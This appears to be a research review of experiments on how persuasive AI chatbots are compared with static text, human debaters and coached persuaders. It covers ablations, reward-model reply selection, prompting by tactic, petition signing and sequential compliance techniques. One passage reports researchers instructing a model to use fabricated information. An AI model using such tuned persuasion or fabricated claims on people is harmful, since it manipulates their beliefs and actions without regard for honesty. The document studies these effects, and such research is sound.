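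The experiment also offers evidence on whether people are persuaded because they feel heard. Participants enjoyed the AI chat more than the alternatives and felt that it addressed their individual concerns better, but it changed their opinions no more than the text did. Opinion change correlated with learning something new and with trusting the source. Once Walter accounted for learning and trust, enjoyment and the feeling of having one's concerns addressed did not predict opinion change. These correlations can't rule out that feeling heard matters, but they fit better with the view that conversation mostly delivers content.

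Official health material is a demanding comparison for chatbots because health authorities have decades of practice in writing static texts. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 930 parents hesitant about the HPV vaccine chatted with one of two chatbots for three minutes, read official health material or received no message. Compared with no message, the chatbots raised the intention to vaccinate by 7.1 and 10.3 points on a 100-point scale. Neither beat the official material, and the chatbot that wrote short, conversational replies did significantly worse than it. Its short replies presumably conveyed less information in the three minutes available.

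One small study with even tighter control over content points the other way. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 43 people an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game about recycling or public transport. All three versions used the same five arguments, each with one supporting fact, and a program tracked which facts the chatbot and the game had presented so that none were left out. Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot group said the topic had become more important to them, against 29% of the essay group and 14% of the game group. In both the chatbot and essay groups, 29% said they now intended to act differently.

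The chatbot and essay groups had only 14 people each, so 79% against 29% is 11 people against 4. The researchers also asked people whether they had changed instead of comparing ratings from before and after, and those who liked the chatbot may have overstated their change. A quiz the next day gives some reason to be cautious about self-reports, because people who had played the game reported learning less than the essay readers did but remembered more of the facts.

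### Why do the results differ?

Five of these comparisons have a control group and figures that allow a calculation of the share kept.

| Static text | Effect of the conversation | Effect of the text | Share kept | Main differences apart from the back-and-forth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-word argument by GPT-4o | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71% | Length, time |
| 200-word argument by GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 6.9 | 66% | Length, time |
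| One message answering the person's reasons | 13.1 | 10.3 | 79% | Number of claims (19 against 44) |
| Fact list, Trump shooting | 7.0 | 1.4 | 19% | Tailoring, persuasive aim |
| Fact list, Kirk killing | 7.5 | 1.0 | 13% | Tailoring, persuasive aim |

The effects of the texts vary by a factor of ten, while the largest effect of a conversation is less than twice the smallest. The text is therefore a better guide than the conversation to how much of the effect will be lost. A text that argues a case keeps around two-thirds or more of the conversation's effect, while a neutral list keeps little. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models, topics and countries, but the list format probably explains at least part of the list's weak effect.

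The topic probably also matters, since adapting a message helps only when people need different messages. People believe many different conspiracy theories for many different reasons, and a list of facts about a shooting will miss most of those reasons. The arguments for and against immigration are more widely shared, so one page can cover what most people on each side have in mind. That would explain why Walter's untailored text was about as persuasive as a chatbot, while the fact lists were much less persuasive than one. Nobody has tested this directly by comparing the same formats on both kinds of topic.

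Differences in precision explain some of the apparent conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that conversation is substantially more persuasive than a static message, while *Just the Facts* emphasizes that one message produces most of the persuasive effect. But the first project's shares of 66% and 71% fall within the second's interval of 58% to 101%, so the two projects disagree much less in their estimates than in their emphasis.

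The null result of Argyle and colleagues may be compatible with both. An experiment that can detect a difference of 2 pp would probably have detected a gap of 2.94 pp. But if a static message loses a fixed share of the conversation's effect, a smaller effect means a smaller gap. If the whole effect were only 5 pp, a 30% loss would be 1.5 pp, which would often go undetected.

### Unnecessary is not the same as useless

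*Just the Facts* is evidence that a large effect doesn't require dialogue. One message lowered belief by 10.3 points more than an unrelated chat did (95% interval: 6.9 to 13.7). The paper is much weaker evidence that further dialogue adds nothing, and it doesn't claim this.

The estimated advantage of the dialogue was 2.8 points, with an interval from roughly zero to 5.7, so the dialogue might have added nothing or as much as two-fifths of the total effect. A Bayes factor, which measures how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about 2 to 1, which is close to no evidence either way. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.6 points, about a third of the dialogue's effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

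The first claim is enough to answer whether an AI restricted to single messages would still be dangerous or useful, and the answer seems to be yes. A researcher who tests tactics as fixed messages to predict the effect of a whole policy needs the second claim, because even a modest contribution from the later turns would make the prediction too low. The message that kept 79% of the effect combined evidence, reasoning and attention to the reader's own arguments, so it was a small policy rather than a single tactic. A test message that isolates one tactic and is the same for every reader may keep much less.

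### Does the difference last?

Most of the comparisons measured attitudes within minutes, and the follow-ups provide little evidence about the gap between formats. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month, but that estimate doesn't cover the static messages. If both effects faded at the same rate, the gap of 2.94 pp would have shrunk to a little over 1 pp.

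Walter contacted people again after about 29 days, using a different account name and a redesigned survey so that they wouldn't connect it with the original. The chatbot's effect was still significant, but this follow-up belonged to an earlier experiment on support for Ukraine, which compared the persuasive chatbot with a neutral one and included no static message. Costello, Rabb and colleagues also contacted people again, one to two months later, to ask about other events and other conspiracy theories. They combined the people who had read the list with the control group, partly because so few had returned in the Trump study. The results therefore can't show whether the conversation's advantage over the list lasted.

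The remaining study, the vaccine trial, followed parents in both formats for 15 days. The chatbots' effects faded over that period, while parents who had read the official material still reported a higher intention to vaccinate than those who had received no message. One trial with three-minute chats is too little to generalise from, but it is evidence against the assumption that a conversation must have a more lasting effect because it demands more thought.

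### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the back-and-forth, a comparison should use the same model with the same persuasive goal for both formats. Both should draw on the same information about the person, including anything they wrote beforehand. The static message should also contain as many claims as the conversation and hold people's attention for as long. The analysis should count everyone who starts, because more people drop out of conversations than static messages.

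The studies meet different parts of this standard. *Just the Facts* matches the model, the goal and the initial information, but not the number of claims. Alavi and colleagues match the five core facts but let chats run for up to 25 minutes. Walter supplies the same arguments to both formats, but only the chatbot can choose among them to suit the person.

A static message can't match a conversation in both number of claims and time spent, because people read much faster than they chat. The average conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted nine minutes, long enough for a typical adult to read about 2,000 words, ten times the length of the static message. People would finish a text with the same number of claims sooner than the conversation. A text that filled the same time would have room for many more claims, and some readers would give up before the end.

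The way round this is to use several texts and let the differences between them do the work. Suppose an experiment on conspiracy beliefs had a control group and four others:

- a long text written in advance for everyone who holds a given theory
- a text of the same length that answers the person's stated reasons
- a shorter version of that tailored text, like the single message in *Just the Facts*
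- the full conversation, with as many claims as the long texts

The difference in effect between the two long texts would estimate how much knowing the person's reasons adds. The difference between the long and short tailored texts would estimate how much extra content adds. Any further effect of the conversation, beyond that of the long tailored text, would then come from the exchange itself, including the time and effort people put into their own replies.

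Such an experiment would have to be large. With about 350 people in each of its two main groups, *Just the Facts* could reliably detect a gap of 4.6 points. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the required sample, so detecting a gap of 2.8 points would take about 940 people per group. If half of that gap came from content and half from the exchange, separating the two would mean detecting a difference of 1.4 points, which would take nearly 3,800 people per group.

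Even if a static message and a conversation contained the same number of claims, those claims might not be equally useful. A persuader who writes a message after one statement from the reader has to guess which objections will come next, so some of the claims will answer objections that this reader would never have raised. In a conversation, the persuader can wait to hear the objections. Counting claims ignores this difference, so any benefit from better-chosen claims will show up as an effect of dialogue, even if a static message that happened to address the right objections would have persuaded the reader just as well.

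## What happens when one ingredient of a live conversation is changed?

An *ablation* removes one ingredient from a policy and keeps the rest. It measures how much persuasive effect is lost, which can differ greatly from the ingredient's effect alone. In the invented example, the diagnostic question had no effect alone but added 6 points within the full policy. Unlike a test with a fixed message, an ablation keeps the conversation live.

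Researchers usually remove an ingredient by forbidding it in the language model's instructions, but the model then writes something else in its place. Suppose losing the facts lowers persuasion by 9 points, and the stories the model tells instead raise it by 2. The experiment records a loss of 7. It would record the same loss if the facts were worth only 5 points and the stories annoyed people enough to lower persuasion by another 2. The ablation therefore measures the effect of replacing the ingredient, and the result means little until someone checks what the model wrote instead.

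### Taking away the facts

The first study in *Just the Facts* is the most thorough ablation of a persuasive dialogue so far. Costello and colleagues had 1,290 American adults talk with GPT-4 for three rounds about a conspiracy theory they believed. In the baseline version, the researchers told the model to talk the person out of the belief. Seven other groups each got a version with one change.

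| Change | People | Fall in belief (0–100) | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 333 | 10.9 | – |
| No facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Inform instead of persuade | 127 | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Short replies | 137 | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Person knows the AI wants to change their mind | 132 | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
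| Conversation presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Rated statement leaves out the person's evidence | 164 | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| First rating comes before the person explains their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |

The differences are adjusted for how strongly people believed at the start. The last two rows test whether the effect came from how belief was measured, and it apparently did not.

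Banning facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly made the conversation less persuasive. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it under the ban, compared with 16.5% in the baseline group. The study had no untreated control group, so some of the fall in each group's scores is drift that would have happened without the conversation. If that drift matches the 1.4 points in the control group of the paper's second study, the conversation lowered scores by about 2.4 points under the ban and 9.5 points in the baseline group, so about a quarter of the effect remained.

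Under the ban, the model couldn't use counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason, but it still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The result therefore can't separate the effect of evidence from the effect of reasoning. An AI that argued well from facts the person already knew might do almost as well as the baseline or little better than the model under the ban.

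To see what the model wrote instead, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the first message of each conversation on 16 strategies, which they grouped statistically into five families. Under the ban, messages scored 1.90 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence and 0.77 lower on sources and experts. They scored 1.83 higher on stories and metaphors and 0.58 higher on a family that combines empathy with talk of harm. Rapport stayed the same. By a separate count, conversations under the ban averaged 0.7 specific, checkable facts, against 12.5 in the baseline. For example, one participant who thought the US government had arranged the 9/11 attacks read an appeal to imagine the grief of the victims' families, and began and ended the conversation at 60 out of 100.

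The ban did not cleanly remove arguments, and its side effects could have made the AI either less or more persuasive. Some of the replacement text probably did harm. When people explained why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them, 24% of those in the banned group described it as off-topic or superficial, against 4% in the other groups. An AI that avoids the subject may lose people who would have listened to a good story. But some arguments got past the ban. One message pointed out how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, and invited the reader to imagine a global group keeping a huge one for centuries. That reader's belief fell from 75 to 50.

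The result is still fairly strong evidence that stories and empathy are a poor substitute for facts when the subject is a conspiracy theory. But no group received the usual evidence plus extra stories, so the result doesn't show whether stories and empathy would add anything when combined with facts.

### What six null results can rule out

The study was too small to show that nothing else in the table matters. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. The study could therefore have missed the effect of removing an ingredient that supplied a third of the AI's persuasive power.

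The intervals are more informative than the finding of "no significant difference". The interval for short replies includes losses of up to 1.5 points, but the interval for people who knew that the AI wanted to change their minds includes losses of up to 6.1 points, over half the baseline effect. Costello and colleagues calculate a probability of at least 97% that each of the six variants keeps at least half of that effect. This is useful, but it doesn't establish whether disclosure makes persuasive AI slightly safer.

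Two of these changes also altered more than the ingredient they were meant to change. When the researchers told the model to inform people rather than persuade them, its rapport score fell by 1.42 standard deviations, but its factual claims rose from about 26 per conversation to 33. If warmth and claims both help persuade, the loss of warmth could have hidden the gain from the extra claims. When the researchers asked for short replies, the model halved its word count but cut its claims by only a third. Most of what it dropped was social, with rapport falling by 1.12 standard deviations and evidence by 0.35.

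The short-reply group therefore tests warmth nearly as much as length. It is also the better of the two tests of warmth, because its replies had fewer claims as well as less warmth, so extra claims can't be masking a loss of persuasion. The group showed no sign of such a loss, so I would guess that rapport contributes little to this particular policy.

### Holding the AI to human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) made a much more severe change in their debating experiments. British adults chatted about policy issues with an AI or with elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. Both sides could reason and adapt, so the AI may have won simply because it could say more.

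To find out, the researchers built a constrained version with a target of 51 words and 92 seconds. The delay was easy to impose, but the models kept missing the word limit, some too long and some too short. So the researchers reset the target every day, using

ℓₜ = (E − pₜMₜ) / (1 − pₜ),

where E is the debaters' average length, Mₜ is the model's average so far, and pₜ is the share of conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 61 words at the halfway point, its new target would be (51 − 30.5)/0.5 = 41 words. The method matches the average length and leaves single messages free to vary. The final average was 55 words.

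The constraint reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 pp (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), from nearly 14 pp. It also eliminated the AI's lead over the best human group, debaters who had returned after special coaching (difference 0.0 pp, interval −1.7 to 1.6). People didn't leave the slower AI early. Conversations lasted 6.4 turns with the constraint and 6.5 without it.

This shows that length and speed together matter, but not how much each contributes, because the experiment changed both at once. Delays of 92 seconds add up to almost ten minutes of waiting over a typical conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate claims and think of counterarguments. If so, slower replies would make the AI less persuasive even if it wrote just as much. Sending long messages slowly to one group and short messages instantly to another would help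 separate the effect of length from that of speed.

People's ratings of the AI favour the explanation based on content. Under the constraint, their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the chat fell by 6 or 7 points, so the constraint also made the conversation somewhat worse socially. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12.

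### Can people copy the AI's moves?

The coaching is an unusually direct test of whether tactics still work outside the policy they came from. Forty-three debaters from the first experiment spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, and see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's attitude. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place, which is far more useful than a list of labels.

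The debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). They remained 4.1 percentage points behind the unconstrained AI.

One reason is that the 54% increase amounted to only about 1.6 claims, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. At the rate of 0.30 percentage points per claim from the 2025 experiments, 1.6 extra claims would add about half a point. The coaching result fits that prediction, so it shows that the debaters couldn't use the AI's tactics in anything like the AI's quantities, not that the tactics are useless. The debaters had to type each message during the conversation, without pasting in prepared text, and even after coaching they took 110 seconds to write 59 words.

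The human persuaders may also have had little left to learn about which moves to make. When the AI was limited to human speed, its choice of moves was no more persuasive than theirs. If so, the AI's lead did not come from the part of its policy that people can copy.

The coaching result calls for some caution because the researchers didn't randomly assign debaters to coaching. They compared those who returned with earlier results, so ordinary practice could account for some of the gain. Eight hours of coaching is also a short time in which to change habits formed over years of competition. And the constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation while the coached debaters made fewer than 5, so the AI should have won rather than tied if the number of claims were all that mattered.

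### Telling the AI which tactic to use

An experimenter can also steer a policy towards a tactic rather than take one away. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic one only told it to be as persuasive as it could. Five others each emphasised one approach:

- presenting facts and evidence
- telling stories
- pointing out that other people agree
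- *moral reframing*, which ties the proposal to the listener's own moral values
- *deep canvassing*, which draws out the person's views at length before offering any arguments

The remaining two were the set of devices from parliamentary debates and a "mega" prompt that described all the strategies and let the model choose.

The information prompt was the most persuasive, moving people by 10.60 pp compared with 8.34 pp for the basic prompt. The researchers estimated its average advantage over the basic prompt across the studies at 2.29 pp (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next best prompt had an advantage of 1.37 pp. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

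A model with the basic prompt is already free to use facts, and an instruction to do something else can push the facts out, so the last result doesn't mean that appealing to people's values puts them off. Deep canvassing is also at a disadvantage in a chat of about seven turns, because every turn spent listening leaves one fewer for arguing. The comparison helps a campaigner choose which instruction to give a model, but it is much weaker evidence of what each tactic could do when used by someone who had mastered it.

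An instruction's effect also depends on the model. The information prompt increased the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o significantly more than that of an older GPT-4o. In the March version, it more than doubled the number of claims but reduced the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. A researcher who had measured the prompt's persuasive effect only on the older GPT-4o would have underestimated it for the newer version.

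To test whether false claims explained the persuasion, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It was slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, but the difference was not significant (−0.73 percentage points). The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying works.

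### Changing minds and getting signatures

All of these experiments measured what people believed. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same ingredients also get people to act. They collected 17,950 responses from British adults, who talked with an AI about a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

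The first study compared information prompts with prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. Information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. The effects on signing were similar, at about 12 and 13 percentage points respectively.

The second study compared eight strategies for getting people to act, with about 1,000 people in each group. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Having people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A combined prompt that let the model use any of the strategies had the largest effect, at 23.7 points.

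The effects on attitudes and on signing had a correlation of 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first study. The researchers conclude that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour. The rankings support this conclusion, but the correlations alone are weak evidence. With eight data points, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.8.

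Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. This is a more convincing sign that getting people to sign works differently from changing their attitudes. Supporters need a reason to fill in the form now rather than more facts about child poverty, and a concrete plan or a small promise may supply that reason. So a tactic that shows little effect on a 0–100 attitude scale can still be the one that matters to an organisation collecting signatures.

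The strategies also differed less than their ranking suggests, since the weakest still produced two-thirds as many extra signatures as the strongest. Unlike the control conversation, all eight versions included several minutes of talk about the petition with an AI trying to get it signed. Perhaps that talk produced most of the extra signatures, but comparing the tactics with one another can't measure its effect because every version included it.

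"Information" may also be too broad a label, because it groups facts about the effect of acting with other kinds of facts. When the debating researchers later compared an AI with professional fundraisers, they told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. People who talked to the AI gave away 21.3 pp more of a £1 bonus than the control group did, while those who talked to a fundraiser gave away 6.6 pp more. The experiment had no AI with a different prompt, so we can't tell how much this choice of facts contributed.

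### Why did halving the length do no harm?

Costello and colleagues halved the AI's output and found no loss of persuasive effect, while in the debating experiment, shortening the output reduced the effect by 4.2 pp. The cuts were of very different sizes, so these results may not conflict.

| | Short replies about conspiracies | Human length and speed on policy issues |
|---|---|---|
| AI's words per conversation | 1,226 → 588 | about 1,900 → 350 |
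| Claims per conversation | 26 → 18 | 37 → 12 |
| Added delay | None | About 92 seconds per message |
| Change in effect (95% interval) | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) | −4.2 (−5.5 to −2.8) |

In the debating experiment, removing 25 claims reduced persuasion by 4.2 pp, or 0.17 pp per claim. At that rate, the absence of 8 or 9 claims from the short replies would have reduced persuasion by about 1.4 pp. That is just inside the interval, so the two results are compatible even if every claim contributes equally.

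It also makes sense that the first cut should reduce persuasion less. A model that has to halve its text can drop the pleasantries and weaker arguments, but at 55 words per message it has to drop arguments that might have worked. In the conspiracy study, people had also already written down why they believed the theory, so the AI could aim its few claims at those reasons from the start.

We cannot infer from the short replies and the ban on facts that a minimum dose of information lies somewhere between them, because conversations under the ban were longer than the short ones (829 words against 588) and contained a different kind of text. Costello and colleagues also warn against this inference.

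### Is the amount of information a tactic?

The amount of material is separate from the kind of move, because an AI can make the same kind of move once or thirty times. But the experiments keep changing both together. The information prompt specifies a kind of content but also leads the AI to make more claims, so we can't tell from its success whether facts persuade better than stories or whether more material persuades better than less. To separate the two, an experiment would have to vary kind and amount independently, for instance by comparing one fact, one story, ten facts and ten stories.

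The effect of changing one ingredient depends on why making more claims persuades people, which matters for anyone who wants to test a policy through its parts. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible explanations but can't distinguish between them with their debating data. Each claim may add a little persuasion. More claims may raise the chance of including the argument that a particular person is receptive to. Or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing the items on it.

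If each claim adds a little, a long enough leaflet should achieve most of the AI's persuasive effect. If readers take a long list as a sign of a strong case, even a leaflet padded with weak points should persuade them. The second possibility is more interesting because quantity would then substitute for adapting to each reader, as in a leaflet long enough to include an answer for every sort of driver.

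A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose each claim independently has a 10% chance of persuading a given person. The chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 98% for 37 claims and 72% for 12. The constrained AI should therefore keep about 73% of the full effect, and it kept about 70%. For the short replies, the model predicts a loss of about a tenth, which is too small for that study to detect.

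I made up the 10% figure and chose it because it fits. The coached debaters are a better test, and the model fails it. At 4.6 claims per conversation, the model predicts they would have about 39% of the AI's effect, but they had 70%. Either the debaters chose their claims much better than the AI did, or they persuaded people through something that a count of claims doesn't measure.

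## Do tactics work differently in combination or in a particular order?

The coached debaters were more persuasive than a count of their claims predicts. One possible reason is that a claim's effect depends on what accompanies it and what came before it, which a count doesn't measure.

Tactics can interact by changing what the model writes or how readers react. A model given two instructions may write something quite different from what it would write under either one alone. Readers may also react differently to the same text depending on what surrounds it. Only the change in readers' reactions would carry over to another persuader who used the same tactics, and experiments with live models often can't separate the two effects.

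### Crossing two ingredients

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two ways of making a model more persuasive. The first was fine-tuning, or training the model further to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. The second was adding a *reward model*, which predicts how persuasive each possible reply would be so that the system can send the best one. They tested a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with neither method, with each method alone, and with both.

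The reward model raised persuasion by 2.32 pp, and fine-tuning raised it by a non-significant 0.26 pp. Their interaction was also not significant (p = 0.56), so the result gives no sign that the two methods together did better or worse than the sum of their separate effects. This is weak support for additivity, because fine-tuning had so little effect on its own. Both methods can also change a model's whole way of arguing, so neither corresponds to a single tactic.

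The reward model's gain seemed to depend on which model wrote the replies. With commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, it added only 0.63 percentage points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

Results from the same project allow a rough check on whether the effects of larger components add up. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 pp on average. The information prompt was about 1.2 pp better than the average condition, the reward model added 0.80 pp to commercial models in the last study, and giving the AI facts about the person added 0.43 pp. These four figures sum to about 14 pp. The researchers also used an algorithm to pick out the 500 conversations whose combinations of ingredients were predicted to be most persuasive, and the observed effect in those was 15.9 pp.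 The extra 2 pp may reflect the information prompt's larger benefit for the newest models. It may also be chance, since an average over 500 conversations can easily be off by a point or more. Or the algorithm may have picked a different combination from the one in this sum.

Giving a model more tactics to choose from did not reliably help. The "mega" prompt, which let the model mix all the strategies, improved on the basic prompt by less than the information prompt did. A model that mixed the strategies well would have done at least as well as one that always concentrated on facts. In the petition study, the combined prompt came first, but its 2.5-point lead over the best single strategy could easily be due to chance in groups of that size.

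### When two features undo each other's harm

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a much larger interaction, between two features of an AI's style. The 407 British participants read about Harborview, an invented city where experts wanted to reserve money for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, then talked with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

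Every version of the assistant used the same prewritten counterarguments. A warm version praised people's questions and added emojis, while a neutral version did neither. Independently of tone, half of the assistants explained the arguments through analogies with the person's work, studies or hobbies. The measure of persuasion was the drop in people's confidence in the experts.

Warmth alone made the assistant 7.2 points less persuasive, and personal analogies alone made it 7.1 points less persuasive. If these effects added up, an assistant with both features would have been about 14 points less persuasive than the plain one. However, the interaction was +11.25 points (p = 0.017), so the combined loss was about 3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Someone who tested each feature only on its own would therefore have expected the combination to be the least persuasive version,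 but it was close to the most persuasive.

Whether a feature raises or lowers persuasiveness may depend on which other feature it is combined with. Personal analogies lowered the neutral assistant's persuasiveness by 7 points and raised the warm assistant's by about 4, although a 4-point difference could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

The arguments were identical, so this interaction probably comes from how people reacted. Length doesn't explain it, since the analogies added about 21 words to an answer with either tone. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references fit a friendly assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one.

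The result still needs replication. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.24 on a standardised scale, but the one it found was smaller, at 0.20. Significant results from studies with limited power tend to overstate the true effect. The interaction also didn't appear in people's decisions. In all four groups, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

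### The same instruction in different models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le, tests whether a tactic's effect depends on the model that uses it. Each model received either a plain instruction to persuade or the information prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues. The topics were the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The figures below are effects, in percentage points, on the share of people who took the AI's side.

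| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4, first study | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4, second study | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

The first four rows come from a study of 12,988 people in August 2025, and the rest from a study of 6,157 people that November. The paper concludes that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok but hurts GPT.

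The harm to GPT is much better supported than the gains for Claude and Grok. In the first study, GPT-4.1 lost 4.4 points while the other three models gained 1.1 on average. That gap of 5.5 points is nearly three times its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance. GPT-5 dropped even more in the second study. Claude and Grok each gained less than 1 point in the first study, and each of the figures used to calculate those gains has a standard error of about 1.2. Their gains were larger in the second study, but so were the standard errors, at 2 to 5 points.

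This interaction may come entirely from what the models write. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 urged people to take concrete action unusually often, and an instruction to concentrate on information may have led it to drop something that was working. The same "information" label may therefore cover replacing calls to action with statistics in GPT-5 and adding a few statistics to a case that already had many in Claude. Whether or not this explanation is right, an experimenter who tested the prompt only on Claude could be wrong about even the direction of its effect on GPT-5.

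### The same device on different issues

Human-written arguments show a similar dependence on context. *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2022) tested 14 rhetorical elements, such as appeals to authority, comparisons with other countries and attacks on an opponent's character. It used 336 arguments, one for each element on each side of 12 British policy issues, and asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. In a second experiment, these judgements strongly predicted how much the arguments changed people's attitudes.

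The elements differed modestly on average. Appeals to authority were among the strongest, while personal attacks and arguments based on metaphor were the weakest. Arguments that used the same element varied much more than the averages did. Some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments in the set, and comparisons with other countries were among both the best and the worst.

This makes it harder to predict a message's effect from its label. It doesn't show that the elements interact, because each argument used only one of them. The experiment crossed elements with issues, but it had only one argument for each combination of element, side and issue. If an appeal to authority had little effect, authority may carry little weight on that issue, or that particular appeal may have been poor. Separating the two explanations would take several appeals to authority on the same side of the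 same issue.

### Techniques that exist only as sequences

Some techniques consist of two steps in a fixed order, so they can't appear on a list of single moves. Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology* describes three. *Foot-in-the-door* starts with a small request and follows it with a larger one. *Door-in-the-face* starts with a large request, which the person refuses, and follows it with a smaller one. In the *low-ball*, the person agrees to an attractive deal and only then learns of a hidden cost. When Marta, the nurse in the invented exchange, hesitated over the traffic charge, the AI asked her to support a one-year trial instead, which resembles door-in-the-face.

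Researchers often report the effects of these techniques as a correlation, r, between being exposed to the technique and complying with the final request. If about half of all participants comply and the groups are equal in size, a correlation of 0.15 means that roughly 57.5% of those exposed to the technique comply, compared with 42.5% of those who aren't, a gap of 15 percentage points.

*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a 1984 meta-analysis, found correlations of 0.17 for foot-in-the-door and 0.15 for door-in-the-face, even under the best conditions. Both techniques worked only for requests that served a good cause. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found 0.14 for agreeing to the request but only 0.08 for carrying it out, so measuring only agreement would overestimate how much the technique changes behavior.

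*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 published comparisons. Overall, 53.7% of people complied after a low-ball, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full terms at the outset, a correlation of 0.21. The paper pooled participants from all the studies, so differences in how hard the requests were could distort the totals. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* (2016) found a smaller correlation of 0.16 among 4,733 people.

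Of the three techniques, the low-ball provides the clearest evidence about order. Both groups learn the same final price, one before agreeing and the other after. In studies of the other two techniques, the control group typically hears only the final request, so the comparison shows that an earlier request helps, but not that the reverse order would do worse.

The same tactic in the same order can also raise or lower donations, depending on how far the second request goes beyond the first. In a 1989 experiment that Burger and Caputo describe, everyone was eventually asked for $2 for a cancer charity. When people heard the full amount at once, 26.3% gave it. When they first agreed to $1.50 and then heard the rest, 40.5% did. Only 18.9% gave the full amount when the request started at $1, and 10.8% when it started at 50 cents.

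The techniques' effects can also depend on timing and on who asks. Door-in-the-face worked only when the second request followed quickly, while a delay made no difference to foot-in-the-door. In two studies, the low-ball's effect shrank or disappeared when a different person delivered the higher price, perhaps because people felt committed to the person who had asked first. A static message containing only the second request would not create that commitment.

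*The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) argues that a first request sets off several psychological processes at once. People who grant it may come to see themselves as helpful, but they may also resent the pressure. The balance between these processes could explain why the technique sometimes fails or makes people less willing to comply.

An AI can use these sequences too. The series of growing commitments in the petition study resembles foot-in-the-door, and it produced more signatures than giving information did. But the study didn't test the same commitments in another order, so the advantage may come from asking for commitments, whatever their order.

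### Did the reward model learn timing?

The reward model is a promising place to look for order effects in live AI persuasion, because it judged each reply in the light of the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would turn out to be from its course up to a given point. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last study, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. In the notation used earlier for a policy, the choice was

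aₜ = the candidate a with the highest R(hₜ₋₁, a),

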